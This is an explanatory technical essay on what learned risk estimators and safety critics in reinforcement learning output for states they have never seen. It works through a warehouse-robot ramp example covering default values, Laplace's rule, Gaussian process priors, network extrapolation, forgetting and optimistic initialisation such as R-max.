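# What Learned Risk Estimators Assume About States They Have Never Visited

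## What a risk estimator must say about a state it has never seen

A learned risk estimator is a function, fitted to recorded experience, that predicts the probability or severity of failure in a given situation. Engineers use such functions to stop a robot before it makes a dangerous movement, or to keep a learning system out of trouble during training. The function returns a number for any input in the right format, including one unlike anything in the records. A prediction of 0.01 may rest on ten thousand recorded trips or on none, and the software that acts on it treats both cases the same way. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that safety checks built on trained models may for this reason fail silently when the real world differs enough from the training data.

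Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is what the system does next, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A failure here is a state the designers have marked as unacceptable, such as a fall or a collision. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight once for every step between the event and the present. At a discount factor of 0.7, an event three steps away counts for 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of its full weight.

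Suppose a warehouse robot has made thousands of trips along level aisles, and one day a shorter route opens up over a ramp it has never driven on. The robot's policy proposes taking the ramp. Before the robot moves, a risk estimator predicts the chance of failure, which here means tipping over or dropping the load. If that chance is above 0.05, the robot must do something else. The estimator has no data on this ramp, but it still returns a number, and whether the robot takes the ramp depends on that number. This is the default value, the risk that an estimator reports for a state on which it has no data.

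### The safety critic

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) defined risk as the probability that a policy ends up in an error state. Their system learns this risk separately, and the policy must keep it under a limit that the user sets. They objected to simply attaching a large penalty to failure and letting the policy learn to avoid it, because that leaves the actual probability of failure unknown. They also thought it wrong to combine the harm of an explosion with a chemical plant's yield in a single measure when lives are at stake.

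Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a neural-network version and called it a safety critic. (A critic, in reinforcement learning, is a function that scores actions by their expected consequences.) Theirs scores an action by the probability that failure follows, and it learns that probability from a recursion:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the predicted risk of taking action a in state s. The term c is 1 if s is already a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. E[Q(s′, a′)] is the average predicted risk one step later, taken over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy may choose there. In a failed state, the second term is zero and the risk is 1. In any other state, the risk is the discounted average risk one step later. Training takes recorded steps, computes the right-hand side from a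 slightly older copy of the critic, and moves Q(s, a) slightly towards it. A recorded fall raises the predicted risk of the step before it, then of each earlier step in turn.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the same recursion in *Recovery RL* and point out that with a discount of 1 the value equals the probability of a future failure. With a smaller discount, the value is never above the true risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki noted, but it can be far below it. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount of 0.7, which gives a value of about 0.058 to a robot that is certain to fall in eight steps and 0.040 to one that is certain to fall in nine. A threshold of 0.05 would let the second robot continue, even if this was its last chance to brake.

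The policy proposes actions, the trained critic discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the policy picks among the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two thresholds on a simulated course with a narrow bridge between two lava pits. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then to run at 0.4. The robot fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it.

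The paper proves that the filter keeps the discounted risk under the threshold, but the proof assumes that the training data cover every state and action the system later encounters. The ramp violates that assumption. The paper's closing discussion leaves out-of-distribution queries to the critic (queries unlike the training data) for further study.

Risk estimators routinely have to assess states they have never seen. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one reason. A critic often learns from data collected by a cautious policy whose only objective is to avoid failure. At deployment, it has to evaluate a different policy that is carrying out a task and takes actions the cautious policy rarely took, such as dragging a bag along a table.

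The recursion was still in use six years later, when Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a critic of the Srinivasan type on robot manipulation tasks and then tested it on altered scenes. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe trials it flags and the share of safe trials it passes; guessing scores 0.5. For a simulated robot that pulls a block out of a stack, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.66. For a real arm that plugs in a USB connector, with new objects and cable layouts around it, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Both kinds of error increased, so unfamiliar input did not make this critic uniformly optimistic or pessimistic. In the block task, it missed 39 per cent of the unsafe trials, up from 23, and raised false alarms on 29 per cent of the safe ones, up from 7. These scenes were variations on known tasks, a milder change than meeting a ramp for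 the first time.

### Three starting values for the ramp

The simplest estimator is a table with one entry for each state and action. Experience changes the entries, and an entry without experience keeps its initial value regardless of the actual risk. If the designer filled the table with zeros, the ramp has an estimated risk of 0 and the filter lets the robot drive. If the designer filled it with the worst case, the ramp has an estimated risk of 1 and the filter blocks the robot.

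Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events with few or no observations, gives an estimate for an unvisited state that depends on how the possible outcomes are counted. After k failures in n trials, it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2), as though one failure and one success had been recorded before the first trial. For the ramp, k and n are both 0, so the rule gives 1/2. That is ten times the threshold, so the filter blocks the drive. Like the 0 and the 1, the 1/2 is not a measurement, since it comes from counting two possible outcomes. If we count three instead (safe arrival, tip-over and dropped load) and give each one imaginary observation, the chance of failure on the same ramp becomes 2/3.

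The default risk assigned to the ramp also affects the estimates for the aisle leading to it, because the recursion computes the risk of each step from the predicted risk of the next. Suppose the policy always continues up the ramp and the discount is 0.7. A default of 1 then gives the last step before the ramp a risk of 0.7 and the step before that 0.49. The risk stays above 0.05 for eight steps back, on floor the robot has crossed many times. A default of 0 adds no risk to any of these steps.

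### Zero failures in zero trials

The ramp has had no trials, so its lack of failures is not evidence that it is safe. A failure rate is failures divided by trials, and 0/0 has no value. Drug safety has a milder form of the problem, because at least some patients have taken the drug. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no cases of a suspected reaction does not show that the drug cannot cause it. Reviewers should ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how hard they looked. A record with no cases does support an upper limit on how often the reaction occurs.

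Let p be the true chance of failure on one drive. The chance of n drives in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the p at which this chance equals 0.05, since any larger p would make such a run even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and trust it for n above about 30. To get the ramp's bound down to 0.05, the robot needs 60 drives without a failure (59 by the exact formula). When n = 0, (1 − p)^n equals 1 for every p, so the record rules out no value of p and the bound stays at 1.

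| Failure-free drives on the ramp | Observed failure rate | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

With Laplace's rule, the filter would open the ramp after 18 clean drives, when the estimate is exactly 0.05 and so no longer above the threshold. With the upper bound, it would open the ramp after about 60. A designer who writes "block above 0.05" therefore has to decide whether the filter should use the best guess from Laplace's rule or the upper bound. The upper bound errs on the high side. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a reaction that nobody has observed.

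Both columns also assume that the drives are alike. Sixty dry runs with an empty tray are weak evidence about a full load on a wet surface. A filter that blocks the first drive also blocks the other 59, so evidence that the ramp is safe has to come from outside the filter, for example from a person at the controls or from a simulator.

### The same zero, for reward and for risk

Much software also starts its estimates at zero by default. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, observe that common ways of setting up a neural network give first outputs near zero. They were writing about reward, and where rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest total a system can collect. An untried action therefore starts with the worst possible estimate. In their example, one action is worth 0.1 and the other is worth 1. A system that starts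 both estimates at zero and always takes the action with the higher estimate makes its first choice at random. The chosen action's estimate then rises above zero, so the system repeats that action for ever, even if it is the one worth 0.1.

If all rewards are negative, the same starting value of zero is the highest possible total, so an untried action looks better than any tried one. This effect is strong enough to confound experiments. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) proposes an exploration method whose added rewards are all negative, so its starting values of zero already encourage the system to visit new places. To separate this effect from the method's own merit, the paper also tested the rival methods with optimistic starting values. They improved but still performed worse than the proposed method.

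A default of 0 is optimistic for risk, as it is for negative rewards, because no probability of failure is lower. A pessimistic default is a high number for risk and a low one for reward. Designers may be used to non-negative rewards, where a default of 0 makes a system stick to what it has tried, but in a safety critic the same default favours untried actions. Suppose an obstacle in the aisle raises the estimated risk of every familiar manoeuvre above 0.05. The untried ramp, still at 0, is then the only action that passes the filter, so the robot is sent onto it.

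All this holds for a table of zeros, but a network may not output zero for a state it has never seen. Shithil and Liu pass their critic's raw output through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, which turns a raw zero into 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues report that early in training their critic overestimated risk and rejected most of the safe actions. One has to measure what a trained network outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

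### New states, unfamiliar states and two kinds of uncertainty

A never-visited state does not occur in the estimator's training data. With continuous measurements, nearly every state qualifies. A robot that passes a shelf two centimetres further left than ever before is in a new state, but this is no cause for concern. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state is unlike the training data, so identifying one requires some measure of distance. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) places the familiar case at the origin of a coordinate system and treats an input's distance from the origin as the degree to which it is OOD. If the robot has already driven twenty ramps with the same slope and surface, a new ramp is never-visited but hardly OOD. If it has driven only on level floors, the ramp is both. The distance also depends on which measurements are used. A grey ramp may be very close to a grey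 floor in camera images but far from it in tilt sensor readings.

Researchers also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that someone who knew the true probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty but would still face all of the aleatoric uncertainty. If the ramp causes a failure on one drive in 50, depending on how a wheel catches a joint in the surface, aleatoric uncertainty keeps even someone who knows that rate from predicting whether the next drive will fail. The robot's designers also have epistemic uncertainty, because they don't know whether the rate is one in 50 or one in two.

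A single risk number doesn't distinguish between a measured risk and a lack of data. Laplace's rule gives 0.5 both for a ramp that nobody has driven and for a ramp with 500 failures in 1,000 drives. Ten more drives could change the first estimate a lot but would barely change the second.

The textbook test for epistemic uncertainty is whether more data reduces it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some ignorance survives any amount of data of the same kind and can be reduced only by sampling from somewhere else. The ramp is a good example, because another million trips along level aisles would leave it as unknown as before. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning and that researchers use it inconsistently. The textbook distinction is adequate for the ramp, as long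 as "more data" means drives on ramps.

### Four views of the default

There are four views on what the estimator should return for the ramp. The first is to count the ramp as safe until a drive shows otherwise. Exploration methods such as R-max take this approach, and Amodei and colleagues describe them as viewing untried actions optimistically and making no attempt to avoid danger. The second is to count the ramp as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe, even though this keeps the robot on the floors it knows. The third, intermediate view is to estimate the uncertainty and count it against the action. Shithil and Liu's robot switches to a recovery manoeuvre when either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high. UNISafe, a safety filter, deliberately treats OOD states as unsafe, and in *When World Models Lie* (2026) it does this often enough to stall a robot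 arm. The fourth view is that no number is appropriate, and that the robot should hold back and ask someone when a mistake could be irreparable.

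## What trained estimators actually output in unvisited states

A table's default value is easy to find because the designer typed it in. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes this default explicit by treating every state and action missing from the data as a step into an artificial end state that returns the table's initial value. Otherwise, the training target would have no value. Other estimators also have defaults, but designers seldom choose them. These defaults depend on the method and the data, and are often low where failures are rare.

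### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process fits a function to data and returns two numbers for each input, a predicted value and a variance that measures how far off the prediction may be. Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026), in *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, give the standard formulas for a new input x\*:

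μ\*(x\*) = μ(x\*) + k(x\*, X)(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − μ(X))

σ\*²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, X)(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(X, x\*)

X contains the recorded states and y the values measured there. The prior mean μ is the designer's guess at the value before seeing any data. The kernel k gives the prior covariance between the values at two states, and the matrix K contains these covariances for every pair of recorded states. The variance of the measurement noise is σₙ², and I is the identity matrix. A common kernel is k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), which falls from σ_f² towards zero as the two states move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ.

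Far from all the data, k(x\*, X) is nearly zero, so only the first term in each formula contributes much. The prediction returns to the prior mean, and the variance returns to its prior value, σ_f².

Suppose engineers have only one measurement, a risk of 0.20 on a ramp with a slope of 4 degrees. They use a prior mean of zero, a length scale of 2 degrees and a σ_f of 0.1, and they ignore measurement noise.

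| Slope of the ramp | Predicted risk | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° (measured) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6° | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 8° | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 10° | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A filter that uses only the predicted risk, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks the 4-degree ramp and allows the 8-degree one. The steeper ramp has a lower predicted risk only because nobody has measured it. A filter that adds two standard deviations to the prediction blocks all four.

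A zero prior mean, as in this example, is the usual choice. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) uses one when no prior knowledge is available, and *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) calls it common practice because researchers typically normalise their data first. If engineers normalise by subtracting the average measured risk before fitting and add it back afterwards, the prediction far from the data is that average, which is also low for a robot that has only operated on level floors.

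*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) uses a Gaussian process to model a safety measure where zero means failure can no longer be avoided, so a prior mean of zero would be pessimistic.

Zarabini and colleagues deliberately choose an optimistic default. Their Gaussian process models a barrier function, which is positive where the robot may go and negative at obstacles. They give it a positive prior mean m₀ and assign a negative value to every obstacle point that the sensor detects. The barrier doesn't depend on the variance. Around a single detected point, it equals m₀ − A exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance from the point and A is a constant larger than m₀. It crosses zero at r = ℓ√(2 ln(A/m₀)), and all space beyond that distance counts as free. Zarabini and colleagues prove that the robot keeps a prescribed distance from every obstacle, assuming that the sensor's points cover the whole obstacle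 boundary to within a known gap and that the boundary moves no faster than a known speed. Around an obstacle that the sensor missed, the barrier stays at m₀ and the controller treats the spot as free space.

### Networks that continue a trend

A neural network has no prior mean to return to, and it does not keep its initial outputs in unvisited states, because training changes weights that all inputs share. Its outputs far from the data depend a good deal on its design. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3 and then queried them outside that range. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, continued in a straight line with roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data. A network of GELU units, a smoother relative that is standard in transformers, returned about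 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. With sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the value at the edge of the data is 9.

For a risk estimator of this type, the direction of a slight trend can decide whether the ramp passes. An estimator whose only input is the tilt reading might have a raw output of −4.6 on a level floor, which the usual S-shaped function turns into a risk of 0.01. If the raw output rises by 0.2 per degree across the nearly level floors in the data, a 10-degree ramp gets −2.6, a risk of 0.07, and the filter blocks it. If the raw output falls by 0.2 per degree, perhaps because the sloping parts of the floor happen to be the least crowded, the ramp gets −6.6, a risk of 0.001, and the filter lets it pass.

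Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread, limits this runaway behaviour. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks, whose prediction, averaged over random starting weights, equals that of a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero. The kernel of a plain network grows with the size of the input instead of fading with distance, so the prior mean does not pull predictions back to zero, and for some datasets they grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the kernel, and therefore the prediction.

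Ziomek and colleagues tested finite networks on 45,730 records of protein structures, training on the smaller proteins and predicting a structural measurement for the larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50 per cent of the variation among the larger proteins, against 31 per cent for a plain network, although the two types did almost equally well on the smaller ones. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that bounded predictions are correct. Their bound also grows with the number of training examples, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether the ramp will score above or below 0.05.

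### Reversion to the best constant

With high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, the default is often predictable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a single constant. It lies close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input:

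f\* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The formula does not include the input. For squared error, f\* is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, f\* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a network that predicts both a value and a spread, f\* is the average label with a wide spread.

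Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets: corrupted CIFAR10 photographs, ImageNet objects as sketches and artistic renditions, household items in other visual styles, two collections (BREEDS) with unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces whose age the network had to estimate, and Amazon reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means it did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant. The trend held for both convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions. For the Amazon reviews, though, they strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model may well be less sure of those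 even without a shift.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer multiplies the incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which is the same for every input. After training, the matrix responds strongly only to the few directions in which the features of the training data lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks those features. After several layers, little is left except the accumulated biases. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking on rotated digits and noisy photographs. They also computed what the network outputs when a late layer receives no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant. Networks with and without normalisation layers gave similar results.

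It is less clear why the biases should add up to that constant. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-class network with labels +1 and −1, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias then matches the constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. This is doubtful when failures are rare, because the examples nearest the boundary come from both sides of it, so failures may be far more common among them than in the whole dataset.

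Kang and colleagues also used this effect to get a model to abstain on unfamiliar images. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network learned to predict the reward of each option, and the system took the option with the highest prediction. With ten classes, always naming the same one is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The constants are thus −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions approached these constants and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, since "abstain" is never the right label in its training data. On four datasets, the two did about equally well on familiar images, and the reward predictor did increasingly better than the classifier as the shift grew. Kang and colleagues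 say better methods for abstaining probably exist, and that they used this one to show that the choice of training target determines the default prediction.

They also report exceptions. Digits altered to fool the network pushed its predictions away from the constant. So did speckled noise on the face photographs, which made the network predict higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers, which predict particular classes too often under distribution shift, such as "geyser" for foggy images. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a specific wrong prediction because it resembles something in the training data.

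Later work has narrowed where reversion applies. Rocha and colleagues accept the result for high-dimensional inputs, networks with normalisation layers and outputs confined to a fixed range, but they maintain their own finding that plain regression networks with few inputs produce runaway predictions. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) moved queries steadily further outside the training range of a small transformer with ten inputs, and the predictions settled at finite values. In a related test with inputs spread three times as widely as in training, the normalised error rose from 0.23 to 0.77, about what a model would score by always predicting zero. *XQCfD* (2026) avoids relying on reversion. It calls network behaviour outside the data undefined and builds a policy network that falls back on random actions there, because its designers want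 random exploration in new states.

Rocha and colleagues think predictions that converge to a constant may be more dangerous in practice than predictions that become extreme, because people are less likely to question a plausible value.

### What reversion would mean for a risk estimator

Suppose a camera-based estimator trains on 10,000 labelled states, of which 100 led to failure (label 1) and 9,900 did not (label 0). The constant output that minimizes squared error is the average label, 0.01. The same constant minimizes cross-entropy, because −0.01 ln p − 0.99 ln(1 − p) is smallest at p = 0.01. If the estimator reverts to this constant on the ramp, the filter lets the robot drive, because 0.01 is below its threshold of 0.05. The robot is then allowed onto the ramp because of the failure rate on level floors, without anyone having judged ramps safe.

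When the data contain few failures, engineers often balance the classes by sampling failures and safe states equally often in training. The constant then rises to 0.5, and the filter blocks the ramp. Weighting each failure slightly more than five times as heavily as a safe state would be enough to raise the constant to 0.05.

But balancing also raises the predictions for familiar states. It multiplies the odds of failure by 99 everywhere, so a familiar manoeuvre with a true risk of one in 1,000 now scores 0.09, and the filter blocks it too. The engineers can correct for this by converting the threshold of 0.05 to its equivalent on the new scale, 0.84, but then the ramp, at 0.5, passes again. So balancing keeps the robot off the ramp only if the engineers accept a much stricter filter on familiar floors.

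These figures follow from the definition of the constant. Kang and colleagues ran no experiments on risk. The derivation applies to an estimator trained on fixed labels, and it extends to safety critics only by analogy, because a critic's training targets include its own predictions for the next state. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning, the family of methods that includes such critics, for future work. A critic that ignored its input would settle at a constant q equal to its average training target. If one recorded state in 100 is a failure, then q = 0.01 + 0.99 × γ × q, where γ is the discount. A discount of 0.7 gives q = 0.033, which passes the filter, and a discount of 0.99 gives q = 0.50, which does not.

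The closest evidence from reinforcement learning concerns reward. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, trained a value function on a simulated roundabout, then tested it on familiar kinds of vehicle in combinations absent from the training data. It assigned these states values similar to those of familiar states, whether the drive went on to succeed or fail. Duan and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but the test can't distinguish memorisation from reversion to an average, which would produce the same pattern.

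A risk critic can output low values even without reversion. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) trained cost critics, which predict accumulated cost, a quantity related to risk, on a simulated highway. When only the moment of failure was labeled, the predicted cost was high at the failure and near zero elsewhere, including in states already dangerously close to other vehicles. After the researchers spread the cost over the steps leading up to each failure, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

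### How one default reaches the states around it

Suppose the robot has often driven to the foot of the ramp but has always turned round there. Its new policy drives up the ramp. The true chance of tipping over on the way up is 0.99, and the discount is 1. The critic has no data on driving up, so it outputs its default risk estimate of 0.

The robot has crossed the last stretch of aisle before the ramp thousands of times. The stretch is harmless in itself, so its risk is that of whatever comes next. If the policy always drives up the ramp, the true value is 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, but the critic calculates 1 × 0 = 0. More trips along the aisle don't correct the error, because each one repeats the same calculation. If the policy drives up only half the time and otherwise turns around at a known risk of 0.02, the true value is 0.505, but the critic calculates 0.01, which is still under the threshold.

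A policy that searches for the best action makes errors in unvisited states worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that when estimating reward, the training target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, which is often one whose value the network has overestimated. For risk, the policy searches for the lowest estimate. If 20 untried actions are all dangerous and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of an estimate below 0.05, the chance that at least one falls below that threshold is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. World models can cause a related error when they predict that an unfamiliar action leads back to familiar, safe states.

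### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A network's risk estimate can also fall for a dangerous state the system has visited, because the system has learned to avoid it. Suppose the 10,000 states in the example above come from early training, and the robot then avoids failure for 990,000 steps. Failures fall from one state in 100 to one in 10,000, and the best constant estimate falls with them, to 0.0001. Many systems train only on recent experience, which they store in a replay buffer. If the buffer holds a million steps, the next 10,000 safe steps replace all the original failures, and the best constant becomes 0. A table would keep its entries for the dangerous states, but a network's estimates for them can change as training adjusts its shared weights to fit safe data.

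In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated the problem using deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict the total reward of each action. In their toy game, Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a slope at a position between 0 (the bottom) and 1 (the top). Each turn it moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it moves past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A good player climbs and turns back shortly before the top. The DQN learned to do this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and repeatedly fell off. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate settled at a constant level above zero.

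Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. When a catastrophe occurs, the system files the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. The danger buffer never discards anything. Half of each training batch for the fear network comes from either buffer, so the network keeps seeing old dangers however long ago they occurred. The DQN's training target becomes

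y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward, F(s′) is the predicted chance of catastrophe from the next state, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear network's prediction rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5 well before that. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN.

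The results on three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same.

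Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends there. With λ at 40, this bound is informative only if that share is below one step in 40. The method can learn to predict a kind of catastrophe only after the agent has experienced one, so it preserves knowledge of past dangers but provides no information about the ramp. Because the fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, its best constant prediction is 0.5. If it reverted to that constant in unfamiliar states, it would penalise them heavily, though the paper does not test this.

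Forgetting remains a problem in current systems. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms showed signs of forgetting after the task changed. The third, SAC, kept its earlier skills as long as enough old samples remained in its million-step buffer. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared methods that limit safety violations with methods that limit forgetting. The safety methods had fewer violations than ordinary training but forgot more, while the methods that limit forgetting violated the safety limits more often. Combining the two approaches produced the fewest violations and nearly the least forgetting, but earned less reward.

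## The case for treating the unknown as safe until shown otherwise

A low default estimate of risk often arises by accident, from a zero in a table or a shortage of failures in the data, but there is also an argument for choosing one on purpose. Most places a working robot has never been are harmless, such as another aisle, a shelf in a new position, or a ramp with an ordinary slope. A filter that blocks all of them prevents a lot of useful work to avoid a few accidents. Its mistakes can also last as long as the robot does, because the robot collects no data about places it doesn't enter. If the filter instead lets the robot into a dangerous place, the visit supplies the evidence that corrects the estimate, so the mistake does harm only a few times.

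Most of the formal work behind this argument concerns reward, where the optimistic default is a high number.

### Optimistic starting values

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action and revises it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

The learning rate α sets how far a new result moves the old estimate. Suppose the robot makes one choice per trip, between the aisle, which gives a reward of 0.4, and the shorter ramp, which gives 0.8. No trip can give a reward above 1. The trip ends after that choice, so the term with γ drops out. α is 0.5, and the robot always takes the route with the higher estimate, or the aisle if they are equal.

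| Trip | Route (start at 1) | Aisle | Ramp | Route (start at 0) | Aisle | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | aisle | 0.70 | 1 | aisle | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | ramp | 0.70 | 0.90 | aisle | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | ramp | 0.70 | 0.85 | aisle | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | ramp | 0.70 | 0.825 | aisle | 0.375 | 0 |

If the estimates start at 1, the first trip lowers the aisle's estimate, so the untried ramp looks better. If they start at 0, the robot never tries the ramp.

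Now suppose the ramp gives a reward of only 0.1. Two trips over it lower its estimate from 1 to 0.325. The aisle's estimate never falls below 0.4, so the robot doesn't take the ramp again. Each trip gave 0.3 less than the aisle would have, so the robot loses 0.6 in total. The robot that started at 0 and missed a good ramp loses 0.4 on every trip for as long as it works.

Starting estimates that are too optimistic slow learning. *ReversedQ* (2026) examines an algorithm that starts its estimates at twice the largest total reward possible in the environment, because a proof about its performance required the extra margin. Halving the starting values made it learn much faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot above would need 11 trips over the bad ramp to give it up if the estimates started at 1, and 18 if they started at 2. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) also warns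 that optimistic values can lengthen training considerably. The advantage of optimistic values is that exploration fades without a schedule for winding it down.

### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) formally justified what researchers had until then regarded as a useful trick. Its algorithm keeps a model of the environment, which holds a reward and a set of next-state probabilities for every state and action. In the initial model, every action gives the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an invented state where the reward is always Rmax.

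The algorithm computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model, follows it and records the results. The first time it tries an action in a given state, it replaces Rmax with the observed reward. Once it has tried that action there m times, it replaces the invented destination with the recorded transition frequencies, marks the state-action pair as known and plans again.

The proof relies on the model never undervaluing anything, so the plan looks at least as good in the model as the best real policy is in the world. If the plan keeps to known pairs, the model is accurate and the robot earns about what the model predicts. If it earns much less, it must have tried unknown pairs, and it learns from them. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that when the plan's average reward falls short of the best policy's by more than α (here a margin, not the learning rate), the chance of trying an unknown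 pair within T steps is at least α/Rmax. With rewards up to 1 and α = 0.1, that chance is at least one in ten.

R-max eventually stops learning because the number of state-action pairs is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gets within 2ε of the best average reward available to policies whose average reward settles near its long-run value within T steps. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states N, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

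A polynomial bound can still be very large. The proof requires m to be at least (4 × N × T × Rmax/ε)³. With ten states, a T of 10, rewards up to 1 and an ε of 0.1, that is 4,000³, or 64 billion tries of every action in every state. An engineer would have to choose a far smaller m, which the proof doesn't cover.

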